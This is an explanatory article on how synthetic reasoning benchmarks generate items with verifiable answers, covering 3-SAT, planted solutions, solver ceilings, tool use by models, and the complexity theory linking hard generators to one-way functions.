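# Synthetic benchmarks with ground-truth answers and the limits of generator-verifier evaluation

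## What is a synthetic benchmark with a ground-truth answer?

A benchmark is a set of questions and a way of marking the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In a synthetic benchmark, a computer program writes the questions, for example by putting random numbers into a fixed type of puzzle and printing the result in plain English. The benchmark has ground truth if the marking depends on a fact about the question rather than on how good an answer looks to a judge. The benchmark may store the correct answer or use a procedure that can test any answer.

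Makers of these benchmarks want difficult questions that are cheap to generate and have certain answers. It is easy to get any two of these properties together. A program can generate a million addition problems with their answers, but current models solve them with little difficulty. Experts can write difficult questions and work out the answers, but each question is expensive. Unsolved problems are difficult and free to copy, but often nobody can check the answers.

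*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models grade other models' use of software tools, gives typical reasons for using synthetic data. Its 3,808 records were generated rather than collected from real companies because each needed a reference answer that could be certified, and because generating them allowed control over difficulty that existing logs would not. *OpenComputer* (2026), which generates desktop-computer tasks, describes the compromises involved. Its pipeline proposes tasks without considering what the checking software can test, so that the benchmark does not fill up with the tasks that are easiest to check. It then discards trivial tasks and extends the checking software when a good task needs a test that does not yet exist.

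### Why makers turned to generated items

Fixed test sets leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public software projects, was once the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three leading models it tested could reproduce the original human fix or the task's wording for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of both when given only a task's identifier.

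By September 2026 the top score on the set had reached 97.00%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. That score is surprising because OpenAI also audited 138 of its tasks and judged 59.4%, or about 82, to have tests or descriptions so faulty that even the most capable model or person would struggle to pass. A score of 97% allows 15 failures across the set, so the top model must have passed at least 67 of those 82 tasks. Exposure to the published fixes probably explains part of this result.

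Even without a leak, models soon reach the top of a fixed set of questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest anyone has reached and too close together to distinguish statistically. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

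A generator can avoid leaked answers by writing new questions for every test. Leading models taking benchmarks with fixed questions have identified the benchmark and found its answers. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates web-research questions on demand from live data, so it has no permanent list of answers for a model to find.

Even when a benchmark generates fresh questions, a developer can run the same generator and train a model on its output. Training on generated puzzles is already an established technique. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 16,000 of them, and its scores rose on other reasoning tests. It is also unclear whether generated benchmarks last longer. The fully synthetic ones in Akhtar and colleagues' sample show little saturation so far, but they are still new.

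### One item, worked through

The puzzle type called 3-SAT serves well as an example, because benchmark makers use it and theorists have studied it for half a century. It involves variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables, some with a "not" in front, and holds if at least one of its three parts is true. The task is to find values that make every clause hold at once. Here is a small formula with three variables and five clauses:

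1. a or b or c
2. a or b or not-c
3. not-a or b or c
4. not-a or not-b or c
5. not-a or not-b or not-c

Clauses 1 and 2 together require that a or b be true. Clauses 4 and 5 together forbid both being true, so exactly one of them is true. If b is true, every clause holds whether c is true or false. If a is true, clause 3 forces c to be true. So three of the eight possible assignments satisfy every clause.

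Checking an answer takes less thought than finding one. Suppose someone submits "a true, b false, c true". Clauses 1 and 2 hold because a is true, clause 3 holds because c is true, and clauses 4 and 5 hold because b is false, so the answer is correct. The checker doesn't need to know how it was found.

In standard terms, the formula is an *instance* of the general problem 3-SAT. The formula plus whatever a marker needs to grade an answer is an *item*. A program that produces such items is a *generator*, and the procedure that checks the clauses is a *verifier*. The submitted assignment is a *certificate*, evidence that lets the verifier quickly confirm that the formula has a solution.

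An *answer key* is a stored answer that a marker compares with the answer given. It would work poorly in this example, because a marker whose key held "a false, b true, c false" would fail the correct answer above. Such marking is *sound*, since it rejects every wrong answer, but not *complete*, since it also rejects some right ones. This is the reason He and colleagues give for pairing each question with a verifier instead of a reference answer.

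"Generator" has two senses in this literature, and He and colleagues use both. Their "instance generators" are programs that write questions. They also use "generator-verifier gap" for the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking one, where the generator is the person or model taking the test. Outside that phrase, "generator" below always means the program that writes questions.

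The gap is tiny for three variables but can grow quickly. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers 3-SAT items at ten levels, from 5 variables and 5 clauses up to 80 of each. Eighty variables allow about 1.2 × 10²⁴ assignments, while a verifier has to check only 80 clauses. The number of assignments overstates the difficulty, though, because an ordinary solving program doesn't have to try them all and can solve such a formula almost at once.

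### Four ways to make a gradable item

*Solve the question and record the answer.* One of He and colleagues' puzzles shows a grid of numbers and asks for the cheapest path from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Their four-by-four example is:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A short program works out the lowest path total for each square in turn, using the totals for the squares above and to the left. The answer is 24, from the path down the left edge and along the bottom. Items like this are *solver-labelled*, and their labels are as reliable as the solving program.

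A generator can choose the answer first and build the question around it. To make a 3-SAT item, for example, it might start with "a true, b false, c true". Three variables allow eight different clauses, and only "not-a or b or not-c" is false under that assignment. If the generator draws clauses at random and discards that one, the finished formula is certain to have a solution. The chosen answer is called a *planted solution*, and the generator doesn't need to solve the formula to know it. The five clauses above could have been made this way. Yang and colleagues' 3-SAT generator also guarantees at least one solution. Because there may be others, a separate function checks the assignment the model returns.

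A benchmark can pose a question whose answer the setter can check but does not know. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines having to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data could check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. The drawback of using this as a benchmark item is that such a group may not exist, so if every system fails, the marker cannot tell whether the question is hard or impossible.

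Some evaluations don't check answers at all. On Chatbot Arena, people read two models' replies to the same request and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes produce a ranking. The request can be anything, but the votes record only preferences, so a confident wrong answer can win.

| Way of making the item | Cheap generation | Certain answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the question and record the answer | Yes, while the solving program stays fast | Yes, if the solving program is correct | No more than the solving program can manage |
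| Choose the answer first and build the question round it | Yes, even at large sizes | Yes, though other right answers may exist | Uncertain: a large question can still be easy |
| Pose a question whose answer can only be checked | Yes | Yes for an answer the verifier accepts, but there may be none to find | Can exceed anything anyone has solved |
| Compare systems with no check | Cheap to pose, expensive to judge if people vote | No | No limit, but judges may miss errors |

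### Easy to solve, easy to check

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. The class **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Testing whether a number is prime is an example. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that every prime number has a short proof that it is prime, but nobody had a method that put the problem in P until three computer scientists in Kanpur found one in 2002, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.

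**NP** contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the question is whether a round trip through a list of cities exists within a given mileage, and any such trip is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve the problem in polynomial time doesn't need the certificate.

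A "no" answer to an NP question may have no short proof. If the shortest trip anyone has found is one mile over the limit, a shorter one may still exist. The class **coNP** reverses NP, so its "no" answers are the ones with short certificates. "Does this formula have no solution?" is a coNP question, because a single working assignment proves that the answer is "no". Adding the three missing clauses to the worked example rules out its three solutions, which a reader can confirm by checking all eight assignments. A formula with hundreds of variables has too many assignments to list, and nobody knows a kind of proof that stays short for every unsolvable formula.

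A problem is **NP-complete** if it is in NP and a program can translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP is still open as of December 2026. Fortnow is sure they differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A week earlier, just after OpenAI and Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, his fellow theorist Scott Aaronson had written that a proof now felt close. Aaronson was reacting to several such results in one evening (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

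A problem can be NP-complete without needing exponential time. Theorists widely assumed that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, needed exponential time until OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms in October 2026. Those algorithms are still slower than polynomial, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that the theoretical gain may not bring any practical speedup.

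For a benchmark maker, the more important distinction is between two kinds of hardness. A problem is hard in the **worst case** if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. 3-SAT is hard in this sense if P and NP differ. A problem is hard in the **average case** if efficient algorithms fail on most instances drawn from a stated distribution. The usual example is factoring the product of two large random primes. Much of today's encryption assumes that this is hard for typical primes, which would make multiplication a one-way function, easy to compute but hard to invert.

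A generator draws its items from a distribution, so its problems need to be hard on average. Yang and colleagues chose 25 NP-complete problems for their benchmark, reasoning that such problems are difficult to solve and easy to verify. Every item is easy to verify, but the belief that these problems are difficult concerns the worst case, and a particular generator may produce only easy instances. Fortnow makes the general point that P and NP could differ while existing solvers do fine on the cases people care about.

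### Three meanings of "beyond the generator"

He and colleagues write that verifiers let them use problems that exceed the reasoning of the model that generated the problems. Such claims are common and can mean quite different things.

An item is **beyond its author** if the person or model that wrote it could not answer it unaided. This condition is easy to meet. A language model that makes mistakes when adding up grid paths in words can still write the dozen lines of code that find the path with the lowest total. The items are hard for that model only when it has to work without the code. *DRBENCHER* is stricter and discards any question that its generating model can answer, with or without tools.

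An item is **beyond its author's programs** if no program the author has could find the answer from the question alone in the time allowed. A planted item can meet this condition, but a solver-labelled item cannot, because a program did find the answer. For example, a program that picks two 300-digit primes and prints their product already has the factors, without having factored anything.

An item may also be **beyond its verifier**, meaning that nobody can settle whether a submitted answer is right. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone could add up the route's length, but that did not show that no shorter route existed. According to Eurasia Review, researchers had proved by June that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. In May 2004, after a computation equivalent to about 85 years on one machine,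 they closed the remaining 69-unit gap and proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. A benchmark that asked for the shortest route in 2003 could not have verified his answer.

The grid puzzle has the same weakness on a small scale. The answer 24 doesn't by itself show that no path has a lower total, so He and colleagues' verifier has to solve the puzzle again to mark it. This is feasible for a small grid but not for the Sweden problem. Yang and colleagues avoid the need to re-solve their travelling-salesman items by stating a target length. Their verifier only has to confirm that the submitted route is a complete tour and is short enough.

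## How do today's generators make items and set their difficulty?

The travelling-salesman items with a target length come from NPPC, which has the simplest design of the benchmarks described here. Yang and colleagues built all 25 of its problems the same way as the 3-SAT items, with one function that generates solvable instances and another that checks answers. The checking function also reports what is wrong with a failed answer, such as a city missing from a route.

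Textbooks pose NP-complete problems as yes-or-no questions, which a model could answer correctly by guessing, so NPPC's prompts ask for the solution itself. Each prompt also includes one solved example of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, sometimes tried to reuse the example's answer on a different graph.

Yang and colleagues call their design "ever-scaling" and give it four aims. The maker should be able to keep raising the difficulty and never run out of new instances. Checking answers should stay fast however large the instances get. The problems should also have practical uses, such as delivery routing, so that progress on them is useful outside the benchmark.

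Most of NPPC's difficulty levels just make the instance bigger. Its developers chose the sizes by hand and then tested them on models, aiming for success rates above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10. On 3-SAT, DeepSeek-R1 solved every formula with 15 variables, 91% of those with 40, 64% with 60 and 13% with 80. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 2% of those with 80. The paper concludes that NPPC can push advanced models' success rates below 10%, but the developers had picked the top level to do roughly that. The figures are also dated, since the newest of the ten models came out in early 2025.

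### Getting the answer from a solver

Other generators build a question without knowing its answer and then run a solving program on it. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) uses existing theorem provers for logic, an existing planning program for planning tasks and an existing algebra package for equations. A planning task lists possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes, and the model has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Many older generators fix the setting, such as moving blocks between stacks, and vary only the starting position. *Reasoning Core* also makes up the actions, so the model can't rely on familiarity with a setting like block stacking.

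Reasoning Core sets difficulty with a single number. Raising it increases quantities such as the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan, and each item takes longer to generate. The team produced 10 million items, four-fifths of them at the lowest setting, in about three days on 48 processor threads, or about 1.2 seconds of thread time per item. A second set, split evenly between levels 0, 3 and 5, took equally long but contained only 1 million items, or about 12 seconds of thread time per item.

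Lacombe and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 models at levels 0 and 5, with 200 items per task at each level. Scores were lower at level 5 on most tasks, but not all. The researchers also warn that a small fraction of items may contain errors, because the English text can misstate the question that the solver answered correctly.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models, with tests of twelve models in spring 2026. Its generator picks one of 39 puzzle types, such as Sudoku or graph colouring, and chooses its parameters at random. It translates the puzzle into formal constraints, runs a solver on them and writes the question in English. Nobody decides beforehand whether a puzzle will have a solution, and 228 of the 329 items in the finished set have one.

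The model must either give a solution or state that none exists. To check a solution, the verifier adds it to the original constraints and runs the solver again, so any valid solution passes. To check a "no solution" answer, the verifier looks up the solver's original result. This makes the "no solution" items much easier to get right by luck. A program that always answered "no solution" would score 30.7%, and three of the twelve models scored lower than that when they could not run code.

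Pati and colleagues first made an easier set of 266 items, on which six leading models scored between 72.6% and 87.6%. They then widened the parameters and added new puzzle types, and the same models scored between 18.5% and 66.9%. Part of this drop came from how the items were selected. An item entered the second set only if at least one of those six models had failed it, which would have lowered the average even if the generator had not changed.

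*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses solvers that find every solution to puzzles that may have several, and its marker accepts any answer on the list. The maker then knows exactly how many right answers each item has, but listing every solution keeps the items small. The satisfiability items have three to eight variables, so there are at most 256 assignments to try. Marking these items doesn't require the full list, because a verifier can just check an answer against the clauses.

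BeyondBench also adjusts the size of its items to how long an answer the model can write. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Eight disks take 255 moves, and writing them out takes about 3,060 tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's output). If the generator estimates that a puzzle will need more than 85% of the model's token limit, it shrinks the puzzle by a fifth and estimates again. This is sensible, because a model could run out of tokens on a puzzle it is able to solve.

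Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, mostly small open ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% on the hardest of the three suites. The team labels this suite NP-complete, but the label doesn't fit every task in it. One task is to find the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. A standard polynomial-time method can find this order, and the team uses that method to check the answers.

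### Having a language model write the generator

People designed and programmed the puzzles in each of these systems. By contrast, He and colleagues, whose grid-path puzzle appeared above, gave both tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They started with about 100 keywords and asked the model for eight puzzles on each. For every puzzle, the model wrote code to generate instances at a chosen difficulty level, turn each instance into a question and mark the answer.

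The same model then reviewed the code and sample questions, and revised puzzles that failed. To pass, a puzzle had to have marking code that worked without a stored answer, be easy for a program but difficult by hand, or both. Finally, Claude attempted questions at all five levels. The team kept a puzzle only if Claude's success rate fell as the level rose, by more than chance could explain. Of roughly 800 puzzles, 418 remained.

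For the grid puzzle, the level sets the width of the grid, from three squares at level 1 to seven at level 5. Testing whether the level has an effect is better than assuming it does, because the test removes puzzles that are trivial or impossible at every level. However, it can't remove a mistake that Claude made consistently as author, reviewer and test-taker.

He et al. built these puzzles for training and did not use them to rank models. The small model they trained, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 11.2% to 14.3% on a harder successor.

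### Does a higher setting mean a harder question?

On average, items that take a solver longer are usually harder for models too. The solver's median time rose from 0.20 seconds on the easier of Pati and colleagues' two sets to 2.52 seconds on the harder one, while the models' scores fell. Within the harder set, though, solver time barely predicts which items the models will miss. The correlation is only −0.15, and models did about as well on the slowest quarter of items as on the fastest.

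Formulas of similar size and density (clauses per variable) can differ greatly in how hard they are for a solver. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compares two families of formulas that have no solution, both with about 60 variables and nearly the same density. In one family, the variables form a tightly connected network, and the solver hit a median of 5,550 dead ends before it could rule out every assignment. In the other, they form something like a ladder, and the median was 117. Random formulas with more than twice the density of the first family were easier still, with a median of 43.5. A generator whose settings control only the numbers of variables and clauses would not control these differences.

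Some difficulty settings may have the opposite of their intended effect. In Pati and colleagues' easier set, some questions reveal part of a solution, which should leave the model with less to find. GPT-5.5 solved 76% of these questions, against 95% of the solvable ones without a hint, and the other eleven models also did worse with hints. This may be because the model's answer has to agree with the hint. Many of these puzzles have numerous solutions, and a model that knows a standard way to construct one can't use it if the hint comes from another. However, the hints may have appeared on harder types of puzzle, which could also explain the lower scores.

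Benchmark makers can measure difficulty instead of guessing it. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, defines easy, medium and hard by the accuracy of a chosen reference model. Its makers adjust each generator until the model's accuracy on each level falls in a target range, with at least 10 percentage points between neighbouring levels. When they tried other reference models, the levels stayed in the same order but the accuracies changed. The label "hard" is therefore relative to the reference model and will go out of date when better models arrive.

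### The solver ceiling

A solver-labelled item can't be harder than its solver can manage. Pati and colleagues gave their solver up to an hour for each candidate and discarded any it had not finished, probably including the most difficult ones. Raising the parameters would produce more candidates that the solver couldn't finish in time, so the maker would spend more and more computing time on items that never reached the benchmark.

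This ceiling can still be well above what the tested model can do. A generator runs before the test and can take as long as its owner allows. When Pati and colleagues let models run code, they limited each run to 60 seconds and each model to eight rounds of tool use. If an item took the solver 50 minutes, its answer would be known for certain, but a model running the same program on the same constraints would run out of time. Their set contains few such items, though. The solver finished half of them within 2.52 seconds and 99% within about 11 minutes.

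A benchmark can go above the ceiling if its maker gives up certainty about the best answer. *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks such as finding the shortest tour of 45 to 55 cities. Its reference answers come from heuristics, programs that find good solutions quickly without proving that nothing better exists. A model's score is the quality of its answer divided by the quality of the reference, so a model that beat the heuristic would score more than 100%. An invalid answer scores zero. OpenAI's o3 gave valid answers 91.5% of the time and averaged 76.9% of the reference. Because the second figure compares o3 with a particular heuristic, it does not establish how close o3 came to the best possible answers.

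Planting an answer avoids the ceiling altogether, but the way a generator hides the answer can make it easier to find.

### What is left when the model can run code?

Pati and colleagues gave all twelve models the same 329 questions twice. The first time, the models could only write an answer. The second time, they could also run Python programs, with SAT and SMT solvers installed but no internet access. SAT solvers handle true-or-false formulas like those in 3-SAT, and SMT solvers can also reason about numbers and other data.

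| Model | Correct without code (%) | Correct with code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5 | 36.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 |
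| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 31.9 |

The six leading models that had helped select the items gained 28 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 across all twelve models. Code also changed the ranking substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from eleventh place to fourth, and Grok 4.20 fell from second to fifth.

Part of this gain comes from a length limit and has little to do with reasoning. The team capped each response at about 16,000 tokens, which a model working by hand can use up. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 189 items without code, and it had hit the limit on 128 of them. With code, that happened four times. The limit also accounts for about half of GPT-5.5's failures without code, so a higher cap might have narrowed the gap for both models.

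Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended thinking (a setting that lets a model work through a question at length before answering), hit the length limit only 16 times. More often, in 175 cases, it correctly said that a solution existed but gave one that broke the rules. When this model ran a program, the program did the search that the model had not done itself.

In BeyondBench, too, the least capable model gained the most from tools. When Srivastava and colleagues removed tools, overall accuracy dropped by 16.81% for GPT-5, 15.86% for GPT-5-mini and 43.95% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three.

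Using code well is a skill, and it takes several attempts. Pati and colleagues rescored the recorded runs, counting only answers reached within four rounds. Sonnet's score fell from 70.5% to 33.7%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.9% to 63.2%. These are low estimates, since the models weren't told of any limit and might have answered sooner if they had been. Sonnet and Opus also used the solvers surprisingly little, and more than half of their programs simply looped through possibilities.

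### Do NP-complete problems resist tools?

Yang and colleagues argue that NPPC would remain meaningful for models with tools, although they did not test any such models. They accept that code would raise scores, but point out that nobody has a tool that solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

NPPC's premise is about how the work of solving a problem grows as instances get larger without limit. Whether a program can solve a particular item depends on that item, and many of NPPC's items are small. In one of its problems, Bandwidth, the task is to order the points in a network so that connected points are close together. The hardest level has eight points, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and an ordinary computer can try them all in about a second.

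The Partition problem asks for a way to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. At the top difficulty level, the generator produces 80 numbers, none above 800. A program can solve this without checking all of the more than 10²³ possible splits. It takes the numbers one at a time and keeps a list of the totals that some group of them could reach. No total can exceed 64,000, so this takes about 5 million simple steps at most. The method becomes slow only with enormous numbers, which the generator doesn't make.

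The 3-SAT items on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 13% are also easy for a simple program. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so in a random formula with 80 clauses, about (7/8)⁸⁰ of assignments, or 1 in 44,000, satisfy every clause. A program that guessed at random would usually find one within a few hundred thousand tries, which takes seconds. DeepSeek-R1 had to check its assignments in prose, where it is easy to make a mistake across 80 clauses.

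NPPC has no fixed top level, so its users can make the instances larger. This would make some of the problems harder, but not 3-SAT by much if the number of clauses still equaled the number of variables. In such formulas, many variables appear only with a "not" or only without one. A solver can set each of these to the value that satisfies all its clauses, remove those clauses, and repeat. This usually removes every clause, even when the formula has thousands of variables.

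If a benchmark maker did find settings that defeat every available solver, models that relied on the same solver would tend to fail on the same items. Their scores would depend more on the solver and the time limit than on the models. To tell such models apart, a benchmark needs items that a solver can finish but that are hard to describe to it correctly.

Withholding the solvers will only work temporarily, because a coding agent can write its own. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an agent that wrote an SMT solver from scratch. For the one type of constraint it covered, the solver handled nearly as many test problems as the established solvers z3 and cvc5. People directed the agent towards suitable ways to test its code, but they wrote none of the code in the finished solver.

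Many of He and colleagues' puzzles would lose most of their difficulty if a model could run code, since one of the two ways to pass the review was to be easy for a program. The model would still have to turn an English description into a correct program, and it can make mistakes in doing so. Even with code, GPT-5.5 failed 63 of Pati and colleagues' items, and in 44 of those it submitted a solution that broke the puzzle's rules. A short program could have caught these 44 errors before submission, if the model had interpreted the rules correctly and run the check.

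## Can an item be easy to make, come with its answer and still be hard?

A generator that plants an answer can produce questions that its maker cannot solve, but other people may still find them easy. Cryptographers face the same problem, because a secret key must be easy to make and hard to recover. Their theory largely answers the question for benchmarks too. Items can be easy to make, come with their answers and still be hard if one-way functions exist, and essentially only if they do. Nobody has proved that they exist, although almost all modern cryptography depends on them.

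### Multiplying two primes

The standard example is a generator that multiplies two random primes. If the primes are 83 and 97, the question is which two primes have the product 8,051. The verifier only has to multiply the submitted numbers.

Anyone can solve this item by trying small primes in turn. With longer numbers, the item stays easy to make but becomes much harder to solve. To find a 300-digit prime, the generator tests random odd numbers of that length until one is prime, which takes about 345 tries on average. A laptop can do this in seconds, but nobody has published a method that could factor the 600-digit product of two such primes on existing computers within a lifetime.

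Researchers have measured this gap on smaller numbers from the RSA Factoring Challenge, a list of such products dating from 1991. Multiplying the two factors of the 250-digit number on the list takes far less than a second. Factoring that number took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, state the condition that multiplication, or any other function f, must meet to be one-way. An efficient program must be able to compute f(x) from x, but any polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x) for a random x must have only a tiny chance of finding an input with the same output. For long enough inputs, that chance must be smaller than one over any fixed power of the input's length. A function therefore fails the condition if some algorithm can quickly invert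 just the easiest 1% of its outputs.

### The generator and the adversary

In *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, presented in 1988, Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990) worked out when a program can produce hard questions together with their answers. They wanted such questions for testing problem-solving programs and for security. An organisation could publish a formula and secretly give a user an assignment that satisfies it. The user could then prove knowledge of the assignment without revealing it, while an impostor would have to solve the formula.

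They defined hardness through a game between a generator and an adversary, which is any polynomial-time program that tries to solve the items:

1. Both programs receive a length, n.
2. The generator uses random bits to produce a question of length n and a certificate for it. If it fails to produce a valid pair, the adversary wins.
3. The adversary receives only the question.
4. The adversary wins if it finds any valid certificate, even one that differs from the generator's.

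A generator is **α-invulnerable** if every such adversary fails with probability at least α at infinitely many lengths. If α = 0.2, each adversary fails on at least a fifth of the items at those lengths.

This guarantee is weak because it promises only "infinitely many" hard lengths, which may be far apart or impractically large and may differ from one adversary to another. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that anyone issuing real keys would also want to know that hard lengths of a practical size exist and how to find them.

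A one-way function is easy to turn into an invulnerable generator. The generator picks a random w and computes x = f(w), and the problem is to find any input that f maps to x. The prime generator works this way.

The reverse argument applies to every generator. A generator turns a string of random bits into a question and an answer. Let g be the function that maps the bits to only the question. Anyone who could invert g could find a string of bits that produces a given question, then run the generator on those bits to get a valid answer. So if the questions are hard, g must be hard to invert, which makes it a one-way function.

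This argument also suggests a practical attack on carelessly built benchmarks. If a published generator takes all its randomness from a 32-bit seed, it can produce at most about 4.3 billion items for each difficulty setting. A solver that can run code could try the seeds one by one until the generator produced the same question, then copy the answer that came with it.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo with the result that one-way functions exist exactly when an efficient program can sample hard instances together with their solutions. The answer above includes the word "essentially" because it leaves out some technical details. For example, an α-invulnerable generator may defeat adversaries on only a fraction of its items, while a one-way function must defeat them on nearly all. A theorem by Andrew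 Yao closes this gap by combining many weak instances into a strong one.

NPPC's 3-SAT generator plants solutions, so by this equivalence, a proof that its formulas stay hard on average as they grow would also prove that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P ≠ NP. No one can currently prove that the items in a benchmark with planted answers are hard in this sense. The available evidence is that the solvers people have tried so far have failed.

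### From any hard problem to a hard formula

Makers lose nothing by choosing satisfiability puzzles. Abadi and colleagues proved that if any NP problem has an α-invulnerable generator, then SAT has one too. SAT is the general problem of satisfying a true-or-false formula, and 3-SAT is a restricted form of it.

Factoring can be used to make hard formulas with known solutions. A computer multiplies numbers with a circuit of simple "and", "or" and "not" gates. A generator can write each gate as a few clauses, set the output bits to 8,051 in binary and rule out 1 as a factor. Any assignment that satisfies the resulting formula contains the bits of 83 and 97. With larger primes, solving the formula is as hard as factoring the product, but the generator starts with a solution. Choosing random clauses that a planted assignment satisfies does not guarantee this difficulty, and Abadi and colleagues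 break a generator of that kind.

Their theorem also covers the case where factoring is easy and the hardness lies in some problem nobody has thought of. They number all the programs that might be generators and build one universal generator that runs them all. Program 1 gets the odd lengths, program 2 gets lengths 2, 6, 10 and so on, and program 3 gets 4, 12, 20 and so on. At a length n assigned to program m, the universal generator randomly picks one of the 2ᵐ lengths just below n, runs program m at that length and pads the result. A final step translates the question and its certificate into a formula and a satisfying assignment.

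If program m is α-invulnerable, the universal generator has a one in 2ᵐ chance of running it at the right length, so the universal generator's level of invulnerability is at least α/2ᵐ. If the only good generator were number 1,000 on the list, this bound would be too small to be useful in practice. But it would still be greater than zero, and another of the paper's theorems can raise it.

Liu and Pass found a more natural problem, computing the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for a noticeable fraction of random strings. Their proof also suggests a type of item in which the generator picks a length, writes a random program of that length, runs it for a fixed number of steps and shows the length and the output. The solver must find a program of that length that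 prints the same output.

### Discarding the items that an adversary cracks

Abadi and colleagues proved that if a problem has a generator with any positive level of invulnerability, however small, it also has generators with every level below 1.

If a generator has α = 0.2, every efficient adversary fails on at least 20 out of 100 items at a length where the guarantee holds. If no such adversary can solve more than 40, the generator already has a level of 0.6. Otherwise, some adversary F solves more than 40, and a new generator can use F as a filter. It draws an item, runs F on it, and draws again if F finds an answer. Fewer than 60 of the original 100 items pass this filter.

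Another adversary, G, now attacks the items that remain. A program that runs F and then G is also efficient, so it must fail on at least 20 of the original 100. F did not solve those 20, so they all passed the filter. G therefore fails on at least 20 of fewer than 60 items, which is more than a third.

One round of filtering raises the level from α to at least 2α/(1 + α). Starting from 0.2, successive rounds guarantee levels of at least 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8. Each round doubles the guaranteed ratio of failures to successes, from 1:4 to 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1.

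Benchmark makers do something similar when they remove items that current models can solve, as Pati and colleagues and *DRBENCHER* did. But the theorem starts from a guarantee that covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has written yet, which is why F and G together must still fail on 20 items. Benchmark makers have no such guarantee about models. If six models solve 60 of 100 items and the maker keeps the other 40, a seventh model may solve all 40.

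The theorem's filter also cannot let through a faulty item, because the generator has checked a certificate for every question. But when a benchmark's answer key contains errors, models will usually "fail" the affected items, so the filter keeps them and discards many of the sound ones.

### Is P ≠ NP enough?

Abadi and colleagues showed that a large family of proof methods cannot establish that invulnerable generators follow from P ≠ NP, which most theorists believe. Their argument uses an *oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that answers certain questions in a single step. Many proofs in complexity theory "relativize", meaning that they would still work if every program could call the same oracle. Abadi and colleagues constructed an oracle with which P ≠ NP but no invulnerable generator exists. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP implies invulnerable generators would also have to hold with this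 oracle, so no such proof exists.

Their oracle makes a broad class of ordinary problems easy, and it also recognises a few secret strings that have no pattern. Finding the secret string of a given length is hard, although anyone can check a proposed string by querying the oracle. An efficient generator could pose this problem but couldn't supply the answer, because it can't find the string either.

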